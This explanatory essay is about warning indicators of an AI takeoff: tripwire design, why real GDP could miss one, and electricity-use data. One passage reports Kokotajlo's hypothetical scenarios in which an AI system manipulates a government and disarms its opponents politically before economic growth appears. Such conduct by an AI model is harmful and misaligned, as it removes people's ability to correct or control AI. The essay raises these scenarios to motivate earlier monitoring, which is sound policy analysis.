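# Detecting an AI takeoff without GDP: physical and institutional indicators and the policies they could trigger

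## What a tripwire is and what it has to detect

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI-driven progress or production accelerates sharply and keeps accelerating. Nobody has lived through one, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether one is coming. If one came, governments would want to know early. They usually judge the state of an economy by real GDP, the value of a country's output adjusted for price changes, but real GDP might show a takeoff late, faintly or not at all. A tripwire is an alternative that consists of a regularly measured quantity, a threshold that the quantity may one day cross, and a response agreed in advance.

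### Transformative AI and takeoff

The change that a tripwire has to detect is usually called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effects and doesn't require particular abilities. Transformative AI therefore doesn't have to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can do, or a superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people in virtually every field. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

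A definition based on effects suits measurement, because meters and accounts record effects, but it is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Karnofsky had offered a more detailed version, under which AI would count if, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that follows twelve economic series, adds that the transformation must be at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution and unfold in a vastly shorter time. A warning system needs the condition about speed, because parliaments would have plenty of time to notice a transformation that took another century.

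In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered several ways to measure how quickly an AI takeoff might happen. One was the number of years GDP growth takes to climb from 5% to 30% a year. That is easy to measure, but Davidson noted that AI's abilities might grow explosively with little effect on GDP, or a very delayed one. He preferred to measure the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The median in his simulations was 2.9 years, but a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5. Because some of the inputs are very uncertain, the width of the range deserves more attention than the median. Davidson's preferred measure is no use as a tripwire because, as he conceded, the share of tasks that AI can perform is hard to measure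 in practice.

### The three parts of a tripwire

The Maeslant Barrier is a pair of gates that protects the Rotterdam area from North Sea storm surges. According to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, the gates close automatically when the water at Rotterdam is forecast to rise more than three metres above a fixed datum close to average sea level. The indicator is the predicted water level, the threshold is three metres, and the agreed response is to shut the gates. Nobody has to debate whether to close them during a storm, though a team stands by and can intervene manually.

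The barrier's indicator is a forecast because the gates can take up to two hours to sink into place, so a reading of three metres at the quayside would come too late. The barrier can shut for a surge that never arrives and hold up shipping needlessly, which is a false alarm, or it can stay open while the water comes in, which is a missed detection. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed detections more likely. The gates can also jam even when the forecast is right. Rijkswaterstaat calculates that risk with a separate model and replaces parts accordingly. A law can fail in the same way if nobody has the staff or the authority to carry it out.

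One indicator can have several thresholds. The US National Weather Service, for example, distinguishes a river's "action stage", at which forecasters or their partners start to prepare, usually by following a manual, from its "flood stage", at which the water begins to endanger lives, property or commerce. Modest responses start at the lower threshold, while more burdensome ones wait for the higher one.

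In AI policy, the word "tripwire" already has a narrower meaning. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, uses it for a dangerous ability of an AI model, such as the ability to coach a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The attached commitment takes the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a pause in deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by starting the response when tests suggest the ability is near, for the same reason that the Dutch use a forecast. A developer can test a single model for such an ability before releasing it, but a takeoff would have to be detected through its effects on companies, factories and power grids, which may appear some time after the cause.

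### Three feedback loops

Growth accelerates when a product helps to produce more of itself. Three such feedback loops could drive a takeoff, separately or together.

In the software loop, AI improves AI software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems take over research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. This workforce finds better algorithms, training data and code, which yield better AI systems that enlarge the workforce again. No factory is involved, so a company can put each improved system to work almost immediately. Each advance adds to the automated workforce but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty, and fades otherwise. Chan and colleagues note that progress can also be slowed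 by limited computing power for experiments, limited data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can last three months or more. They judge the evidence preliminary and mixed, but consistent with a loop strong enough to compress years of progress into months.

In the chip loop, AI helps design better processors and manufacture more of them, and these chips then run more AI. Part of this loop is old, since better chips have long powered better tools for chip design. It is slower than the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues note, hardware improvements typically require years of manufacturing and construction.

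In the machine loop, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, along with the mines and power plants that supply them. Today a shortage of workers limits how fast an economy can expand. Machines that could do all the work would remove that limit, since they could make more of themselves. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses input-output tables, the US government's record of what every industry buys from every other, to estimate that physical output in such an economy would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. That estimate assumes full automation from the start, and the existing robot industry is a long way from that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years and finds that output cannot rise much above its trend until new factories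 open.

A formula from Davidson's report helps to show why no single instrument would register all of this. He measures the "effective compute" behind the largest AI training run as a product:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute can double because a company spends twice as much on chips, because the chips do twice as much per dollar, or because better software gets the same result from half the operations. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add (for small changes, or in logarithms). When the doubling comes from software, the company buys no additional chips and its electricity bill hardly changes.

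The software loop would therefore show first in company records, through the share of research contributions made by AI systems, the split of the research budget between salaries and computing, and the decline in computing needed for each new method. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, because they use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. The chip loop would show first in factory construction starts, equipment orders and then shipments, all before the finished chips draw any power. Power use may well be the earliest clear sign of the machine loop. New robot plants would be visible sooner to anyone who knew which plants to watch, but self-expanding production would be scattered over many industries, nearly all of which use electricity. The Stanford lab expects rapid automation-driven growth to be energy-intensive even if the machines become much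 more efficient. Monitoring only the power grid would therefore work better for the slower loops than for the software loop, which is the fastest and the hardest to detect this way.

### Timing, units and independence

Economists sort business-cycle indicators by when they move. The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* explains that leading indicators generally turn before the economy does, coincident indicators turn with it, and lagging indicators turn after a recession or recovery has begun. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators* gives building permits as an example of a leading indicator, since people apply for them before construction starts. In a takeoff, an order for chip-making equipment would come before the chips, the chips before the electricity they consume, and the electricity before most of what the AI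 produces with it.

Indicators from earlier in that chain give more warning but are less certain, because firms can cancel orders or leave buildings half empty. The Stanford tracker is deliberately limited to direct measures of economic impact, near the end of the chain, "rather than more leading, speculative indicators". This suits researchers who want to establish whether a transformation has happened, but is less suitable for a government that needs a year's notice.

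An indicator is also measured as a level, a growth rate or a share, and the choice affects when a tripwire fires. A level is an amount, such as the electricity a country uses in a month. A growth rate is how fast a level changes, and it can be restated as a doubling time. A quantity doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, in about 2.6 years at 30%, and in one year at 100%. A share is a part of a whole. For example, the capital share of research spending is the portion of a research budget that goes to computing instead of staff.

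Thresholds on levels are the easiest to understand but also the easiest to misuse, because anything that grows steadily will eventually cross any fixed level. If robot production keeps doubling every three years, it will reach ten times its present level in about ten years, and a tripwire set there would fire without any takeoff. A takeoff means that growth itself speeds up, so thresholds on growth rates are closer to what a tripwire has to detect, but growth rates are volatile, especially when the starting quantity is small. A share can rise just because other parts of the total shrink. For example, a laboratory that dismisses half its researchers raises computing's share of its budget without buying any chips. Shares also can't exceed 100%, so they have to flatten out near the top regardless of the underlying trend. The Stanford lab corrects for this ceiling by taking the logit of each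 share, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the share to the remainder. On that scale, a move from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as a move from 50% to 67%.

Only some indicators are independent of the national accounts, the official statistics of output, income and capital from which statisticians calculate GDP. The accounts combine surveys, tax records and price indexes with rules for estimating what nobody observes directly. Meter readings, shipment records, payrolls and the prices of individual goods are independent because anyone can read them without that processing. Capital shares and deflated output (output with price changes removed) depend on it. Calculating the capital share of national income doesn't require removing price changes, but statisticians must still decide, for instance, how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit.

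By this test, nine of the twelve series in the Stanford tracker belong to the national accounts or are calculated from them. The exceptions are energy consumption, electricity generation and the yield on inflation-protected government bonds. On July 1, 2026, the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", but it rated two series as strong evidence: the capital share of income and the share of software and research in private fixed assets. Both come from the national accounts, and the lab notes that both continue a historical upward trend, so a series can be rated strong evidence without accelerating.

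### Why settle the response beforehand

Measuring all this would be worthwhile even if no policy depended on it. The economist Philip Trammell (2025) makes the case for attaching a policy in advance in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. Policymakers can respond to economic events as they occur when the world changes slowly. But if events speed up a great deal and lawmaking speeds up less, he argues, a timely response will be possible only where "a tree of conditional policy responses" already exists. In a takeoff lasting three years, which is Davidson's median, a law that took two years to draft and pass would come when most of the change was already over. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the software loop, and want governments to prepare responses now and activate them as evidence comes in.

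Trammell's other reason is that people who disagree about AI's effects can still agree on a conditional policy. Suppose some people want a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because they expect wages to collapse and robots to provide something to tax. Others think it a bad idea while wages are holding up. Both groups might accept a basic income that starts to scale up only if the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, crosses 80%. The first group would expect payments to begin soon, while the second would expect never to make them. Trammell suggests the same compromise for safety regulation, which could take effect only if AI's capabilities crossed some threshold. Karnofsky had made a similar case for company commitments. People who think a dangerous capability is imminent expect such commitments to lead to real safeguards,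 and people who think it remote expect them to require little beyond the cost of running tests.

Businesses may also benefit from laws with built-in triggers. The law professor Martin Skladany argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that such laws would let AI companies know in advance which rules will apply and when. He wants these triggers in legislation because voluntary commitments do not bind every company, carry no penalties and leave each firm to decide what is sufficient.

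The bargain's weak point is that both camps must trust the indicator. Someone who accepts the 80% line because it looks unreachable without mass automation gets a bad deal if the capital share drifts there for other reasons. Someone who accepts it as protection against a takeoff is left unprotected if the takeoff arrives and the share stops at 70%. The camps can therefore end up disagreeing about measurement as they did about forecasts. They can also reopen the dispute in the legislature. Skladany considers it a strength that lawmakers could always amend such laws as circumstances change, but this also allows whichever side dislikes the response to repeal it as the threshold gets close.

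Trammell writes that economic indices, if they are chosen well, might track the social and geopolitical consequences of AI more directly than the features of a model do. When a reader, Mo Putera, said he had no good substitute for GDP to suggest, Trammell replied that he had started looking for one but was still mostly reading and thinking. Another reader, Jess Riedel, was less worried about GDP, which he expected to grow rapidly after AGI. But he added that anyone who cares about physical changes, such as a wild increase in energy use, should probably just measure them directly.

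## Why real GDP could miss a takeoff

Statisticians combine unlike products, such as haircuts, steel and software, into real GDP by weighting each one by what buyers spend on it. A takeoff could make many products so abundant and cheap that people spend almost nothing on them, which would give those products almost no weight in the total. Real GDP growth could then stay ordinary while physical output grew extremely fast. It could also stay ordinary for more familiar reasons, such as price indexes that miss improvements in quality.

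### How the growth of many goods becomes one number

Real GDP growth is, to a close approximation, a weighted average:

real growth = (spending share of good 1 × quantity growth of good 1) + (spending share of good 2 × quantity growth of good 2) + …

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example in which a good accounts for 20% of spending, so a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to real GDP. Prices matter only because they help determine the spending shares.

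Under chain-weighting, statisticians update the shares every period and link the periods' growth rates into one series. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adopted this method in 1996. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) gives the exact formula. The BEA values this year's and last year's quantities at last year's prices and divides this year's total by last year's. It repeats the calculation at this year's prices, multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. When prices and quantities change little within the year, the result is almost the same as the weighted average above.

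### A good that doubles every year

In February 2025 Trammell used the weighted average to construct an imaginary economy in which GDP growth slows as technological progress speeds up. The economy starts with a single good, whose output grows by 2% a year. In year 0 an advance lets machines make everything that people could make before and makes a second good possible. Each person's satisfaction equals log(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2. Each extra unit of good 1 therefore adds less satisfaction than the last, while each extra unit of good 2 adds the same amount. In year 0 everyone has one unit of good 1, so an extra unit of either good would add the same satisfaction. The two goods cost the same to make.

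For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods rises by 30% a year. Nobody wants more of good 1 when good 2 costs the same, so all the additional capacity goes into good 2. By year 14 each person has one unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2, and good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending. Then productivity in good 1 begins to grow at 100% a year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Every time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price halves, so people spend the same amount on it as before and its share stays at 1/67:

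real growth = (1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5%

| Period | Productivity growth, good 1 | Productivity growth, good 2 | Real GDP growth | Real GDP growth if good 2 did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

The BEA's formula would give even lower growth, about 1.1%, for a good that exactly doubled over the year, because it also values the increase at the end-of-year price, which is half as high. Good 2 makes everyone much better off, but it cuts GDP growth from 100% to almost nothing.

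In the middle row of the table, GDP grows by 30% a year for 14 years before it slows, so a tripwire set at 10% growth would have fired in plenty of time. The example shows that GDP can grow slowly while the output of one good grows explosively. But GDP would fail as a warning only if spending moved towards slow-growing goods early in the takeoff.

Fast-growing goods often make up a small share of GDP. World production of transistors has grown enormously since the 1960s, but the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) puts semiconductor manufacturing at almost 1% of US GDP after 35 years of growth, up from about 0.1%. At that share, doubling chip output in a year would add about one percentage point to GDP growth.

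### Four causes of a faint signal

People often confuse four mechanisms that could keep measured growth low. The best known is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Some sectors, such as live music, hardly become more productive. As other goods get cheaper, these sectors take up a growing share of spending and pull average growth down. Suppose that half of spending goes on goods whose output grows by 20% a year and half on goods whose output grows by 1%. GDP grows by 10.5%. If the fast-growing goods become so cheap that their share of spending falls to a tenth, GDP growth falls to 2.9%, even though output of both kinds of goods is growing as fast as before. Economists who doubt that AI will speed up growth usually have this effect in mind, and they point to work that only people can do. Full automation would seem to remove their objection, since no such work would be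 left.

New goods can have the same effect even under full automation. In his 2026 essay, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet. The number of performances grows by only 1% a year. People already have plenty of food, so they gradually shift nearly all their spending to quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Recorded GDP depends on the economy's past as well as its current output. If the quartets later disappeared, people would have as much food as if nobody had ever invented them, but recorded GDP would be permanently lower.

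Better data would not fix this. Trammell shows that chained growth tracks people's satisfaction reliably only if everyone has the same preferences and rich and poor divide their budgets in the same proportions, which they don't. He also gives two reasons to expect slow growth in new goods: researchers have to spread their efforts over more products, and firms that learn by producing learn slowly while they produce little. Neither reason is certain to hold after automation, and a new good that grew faster than average would push GDP growth up instead.

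A more ordinary problem is that GDP can miss improvements in quality. To remove price changes, statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator. If an AI service becomes twice as useful at the same subscription price and the deflator misses the improvement, real output appears unchanged. According to Brookings' *Counting AI*, deflators for software are often too coarse or slow to capture such gains. National accounts also count much of what firms spend on adapting to AI as a running cost instead of an investment, so early adopters can look unproductive while they are building capacity. GDP also misses benefits from free services. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite 2025 figures in which 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for the standard subscription. They add that measured output can fall while people become better off, for example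 when a chatbot's medical advice replaces a paid appointment. Better surveys and deflators could in principle fix these problems, but they wouldn't remove the effects of shifting spending.

Finally, GDP figures arrive late. The BEA publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends and then revises it for years. A month's delay is tolerable even in a fast takeoff, but agencies take longer to change their surveys and definitions, which they have to do before a new activity becomes visible. Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to show a transformation "only with long lags". They compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have recorded more engines and more cotton, but not the arrival of the factory system. Detecting that would have required counts of new factories and urban textile workers.

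### Why old prices are no cure

If changing the weights causes the trouble, it is tempting to keep them fixed and value all output at the prices of one chosen year. US statisticians did this until 1996. The trouble is that goods whose prices fall fastest usually grow fastest, so an early base year gives them an enormous weight. Whelan calculated how much US output grew in 1998 at the prices of different years:

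| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

A tripwire set at 30% growth, measured in 1970 prices, would have fired in 1998, during an ordinary boom. Moving the base year forward every few years doesn't help much, because each move revises down the recent growth rates that governments have already used. In 1997 the BEA noted that such revisions had become a topic of debate in budget projections and monetary policy.

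John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) points out that the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, but only what the chip costs at recent prices. Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionized, and that its smooth curve is no evidence that a takeoff would be smooth. He preferred GDP at 1960 prices as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. His description of real GDP fits a series valued throughout at recent prices better than it fits a chained one. A chained series does count the growth in a revolutionized good's output, weighted by the good's share of spending that year, but this makes little difference if the share is small.

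Jess Riedel, commenting on Trammell's 2025 essay, extended the transistor example. If a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and the world now makes nearly 10²¹ of them a year, current production at 1949 prices is worth about 10²⁴ dollars. That is several billion times world output, but it shows only that transistors used to be expensive. Trammell makes the same point with orange juice. If somebody turned the oceans into juice, GDP at last year's prices would rise enormously, but people would gain only free orange juice. Riedel also considered dividing future GDP by the cost of buying today's basket of goods. The result would then depend mostly on the good in the basket whose price had fallen most slowly, which is Baumol's problem again.

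### An AI sector that grows by 2,000% a year

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper published in June, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) measured how much faster AI output grows than the money spent on it. They used estimates of the electricity that US AI data centres use, and the power needs of each type of chip, to work out how many hours the chips ran. They then multiplied those hours by rental prices. By this method, spending on AI computing rose 142%, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity grew faster, by 214%, because newer chips do more per dollar.

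They then adjusted for quality. For inference (running trained models for users), they tracked the cheapest available price at each level of test performance, which fell about 16-fold a year after allowing for longer answers. Spending grew about 2.4-fold, so real inference output grew about 39-fold. For training, they used an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. Combined quality-adjusted growth was 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

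A takeoff requires acceleration, so a tripwire would need to detect growth speeding up. Those two figures are similar, but Korinek and McKelvey applied the same yearly trends in prices and algorithms to both years, so their index could not have shown software progress speeding up between them. They also had to assume that companies split computing equally between training and inference, and that profit margins stayed stable. The largest uncertainty is what the improvements are worth. A post on the blog Conversable Economist observes that extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and much less valuable beyond it, so a 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted output need not mean 2,000% more value to users. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge the gap between test scores and usefulness. Taking such an index literally can be misleading. In 2023 dollars, the part of the economy they call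 "AI GDP" reached $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the entire US economy, although its market value was $251 billion.

Little of this growth reaches the headline figures. GDP counts only final products, and much AI is an intermediate good that a law firm or bank uses to make something else. AI prices also fall almost as fast as output rises, which keeps AI's share of spending small. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if every quality improvement had passed straight into final output. They present this as an upper bound and do not claim that today's error is large. They worry that AI, unlike earlier chips, may come to replace labour instead of assisting it. AI services might then compete with wages, their prices might stop falling, and growth that GDP had missed could enter it abruptly, giving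 a government that relies on GDP hardly any warning.

Investment in AI is easier to see, but it also adds less to GDP than the amount spent suggests. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that US spending on AI and information technology in the first three quarters of 2025 gave a large boost to demand but a smaller one to GDP growth, because much of the hardware was imported. An imported chip counts as investment, but GDP subtracts imports, so the two entries cancel out.

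GDP subtracts imports, so a country could install a vast stock of imported AI chips and see almost no change in GDP until the chips produced something people paid for. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centres and information technology. The calculation makes the boom look more important to GDP than it was, because it removes that investment without also removing the imports that supplied it. For a tripwire, the delay before imported chips affect GDP is a more serious problem than this overstatement.

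Statistics derived from GDP can also give a false sign of a transformation. US labour productivity grew by about 2.5% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this with a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that covers capital as well as labour and excludes the effect of using both more intensively. That measure grew by 0.07%.

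### Output doublings and decisive events

Despite these problems, one of the most widely used definitions of takeoff speed relies on GDP. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. In a slow takeoff, governments would therefore see several years of unmistakably fast growth before the most extreme phase.

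In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this might come before GDP accelerates. New AI abilities would have to spread through the economy first, which would require firms to design products, build factories and bring the cost of AI below that of human workers. An AI system that could manipulate a government might need none of these steps, and could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market, so that the technology changed the balance of power without adding much to output.

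In one of his scenarios, wide deployment of robots and self-driving cars is delayed for years. Meanwhile, AI research accelerates so much that growth, when it rises, jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. In another, world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's definition. But the first human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, and it disarms its opponents politically before growth begins.

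Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come after GDP accelerates. A critic might reply that some growth should come first, because AI has many more ways to be useful than to be catastrophic. Kokotajlo answers only that the opposite order "doesn't seem crazy". By the time AI had automated enough work to raise world growth, say 30% of tasks, it might also be able to do everything needed for at least one route to a point of no return. Nobody has evidence that would settle which comes first. His argument also counts against any other indicator that moves only after AI has spread through the economy, and it favours measurements taken inside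 AI companies or early in the supply chain.

### Why GDP might register a takeoff after all

Most formal models predict that GDP would respond to an AI takeoff. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews this literature and concludes that sufficiently advanced AI would probably speed up growth, both by letting capital replace labour and by accelerating research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Trammell later wrote that economists who study long-run growth overwhelmingly assume uniform preferences, under which GDP is a reliable measure.

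Trammell takes very fast GDP growth seriously. If each robot can build A robots a year and the economy devotes a fraction s of its output to building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. If A is 2 and half of output is reinvested, that rate is 100% a year. Some octopuses multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that A could become extremely large. Robots that worked 100 times faster than people might also compress a thousand years of ordinary economic history, including the invention of new goods, into ten. Trammell still sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. Overall, he thinks there is about an even chance that growth peaks at more than ten times its current rate.

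Riedel doubts that the two-good example shows anything special about AI. In his version, good 2 had always been available, and productivity in making it rose slowly. People ignored good 2 until they had enough of good 1, then shifted their spending to it, and GDP growth fell towards the slower rate without any automation. He argues that the paradox therefore comes from people's preferences and is basically Baumol's effect, which economies have long experienced. If so, the past is a reasonable guide, and AI that raised productivity everywhere would also raise GDP growth. Riedel thinks slow growth after such a change would imply something "pretty weird" about what people want.

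Trammell accepted the comparison with Baumol but not the conclusion. He replied that the advances that automate existing production would probably also create new goods, so the shift in spending would not have to coincide with automation by chance. But he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation. They still disagree about how likely a quiet takeoff is, though neither considers it the most likely outcome. A sustained rise in world growth to 20% would therefore be excellent evidence of a takeoff, but it would come late. Because a takeoff could also happen while growth stayed at 3%, it would be unsafe to rely on GDP alone for warning.

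Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP. He suggests tracking how well off people are with a measure built from interest rates and the value people place on staying alive. He would use energy consumption to track how fast civilization is using up its available physical resources.

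## Measuring electricity and energy use

Electricity is among the easiest indicators to measure, because utilities already meter it to bill customers. A terawatt-hour (TWh), or a billion kilowatt-hours, is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1960, so statisticians don't have to adjust for changes in price or quality. Nearly every machine that could take part in a takeoff also needs electricity. But data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, still account for less than 2% of world electricity consumption, and nobody measures their use separately and comprehensively.

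### Which figures exist and how late they arrive

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they know the load on their networks almost instantly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes that load hour by hour for the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes world totals. More specific figures tend to be published later or not at all.

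| Quantity | Main publisher | Delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on each US regional grid | EIA, hourly | About a day | No breakdown by type of customer |
| US generation, and sales by sector | EIA, monthly | About two months | Data centres share a category with shops and offices |
| World consumption | IEA, yearly, with a mid-year update | Several months | Relies partly on estimates |
| Data-centre consumption | Researchers with models; EIA survey proposed for 2027 | A year or more | Depends on assumptions about equipment |
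| On-site generation | No complete public series | Varies | Bypasses utility meters |

The EIA acknowledges that no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centres use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). On November 27, 2026, the agency proposed an annual survey of every US site designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, and it expects about 1,400 respondents. The survey would collect the previous year's data, so it would not detect a surge that began in January 2027 until 2028. The agency would publish only national aggregates. The notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. The agency's administrator had earlier told senators that its pilot studies, which include questions about on-site generation, were a step towards what the EIA called a "nationwide mandatory survey".

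Two other US measures could produce faster data. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the survey, describes a bill that would require the EIA to add computing sites to its existing utility survey. It also reports that federal regulators have approved a register of customers that draw 50 megawatts or more from the grid that PJM operates across much of the eastern United States.

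Until such data exist, researchers have to estimate electricity use from the equipment that consumes it. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) multiply shipments of computing equipment by the modelled consumption of each device, then add cooling. They estimate that data centres could use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Such a model is useful for planning power plants but is a poor basis for a tripwire, because a change in the modellers' assumptions could push the estimate over the threshold.

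### How a small sector disappears in a large total

Data-centre electricity consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand grew by about 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* reports that consumption at data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%. That was more than 15 times as fast as world demand, but it had little effect on the total.

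As in the formula for GDP growth, a sector's effect on the total is its share multiplied by its own growth rate. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, while the whole world used about 27,800 TWh and then 28,600 TWh:

contribution to world growth = 1.5% × 17% ≈ 0.25 percentage points

The IEA estimates that world electricity demand rose by around 800 TWh over the year, of which data centres accounted for 70 TWh. Without data centre growth, demand would still have risen by more than 2.6%.

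A quarter of a point is well within the normal variation from year to year. Intense heatwaves increased the use of air conditioning in 2024 and helped raise growth in world electricity demand to 4.4%, so growth fell by 1.4 points the following year. Data centres now use 1.7% of the world's electricity. To raise world growth by 1.4 points above its present path, growth in their electricity use would have to rise by about 83 points (1.4 divided by 1.7%), from 17% to 100% a year.

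If data centres' electricity use started doubling every year while all other consumption kept growing at its 2025 rate, world electricity use would grow by about 4.3% in the first year, 5.8% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The first year would look slightly less remarkable than 2024. By the time growth in the total was clearly abnormal, data centres would be using four to eight times as much electricity as in 2025. A government that watched only the total would therefore lose one or two years of warning, which is a large part of a takeoff that might last three years.

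The problem should shrink as data centres' share of electricity use grows. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts that data centres will use 7% of the world's electricity by 2035. At that share, a rise of 20 percentage points in the growth rate of their electricity use would add 1.4 points to the growth rate of total use.

Electricity totals for smaller areas already show the effect of data centres more clearly. US electricity demand grew 2% in 2025, and data centres accounted for about half of that growth. In Oregon, their share of consumption rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade, and they produced 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026). Regional figures can mislead, though, because a company that builds in Oregon instead of Virginia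 causes a surge in Oregon's consumption without changing the total amount of computing. A tax break that attracts data centres to one state could therefore trigger an alarm based on that state's figures.

### What else moves the meter

Weather is the largest source of noise. India's electricity demand grew by more than 6% a year for four years, but by only 1.4% in 2025 because an early and heavy monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and water pumping. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts a rebound to 7% in 2026. If that forecast is right, a tripwire for any five-percentage-point rise in annual growth would go off in India just because the weather returned to normal.

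The effect of electric vehicles is harder to remove from the data, since they cause a lasting rise in electricity demand unrelated to AI. Transport contributed over 10% of the growth in world demand in 2025, up from an average of 4% over the previous decade. That is more than 80 TWh, which is more than data centres added. Heat pumps and air conditioners also increase demand.

Efficiency gains could hide a takeoff by reducing the electricity each task needs. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused sites use 50% more electricity and each task needs a tenth as much, they can perform 15 times as many tasks. In practice, some of the gain goes into heavier work, such as generating video or running an AI agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Electricity data can't distinguish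 between these uses. The energy used per task isn't well known either. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy report in favour of mandatory disclosure, cites estimates for a single chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours depending on the method.

Electricity use therefore indicates how much computing equipment is running but not how much useful work it does. It might also barely reflect AI's effects on the rest of the economy. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because most of the growth would occur in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. But that estimate is for a moderate boost to growth, not for an economy in which robots build more robots.

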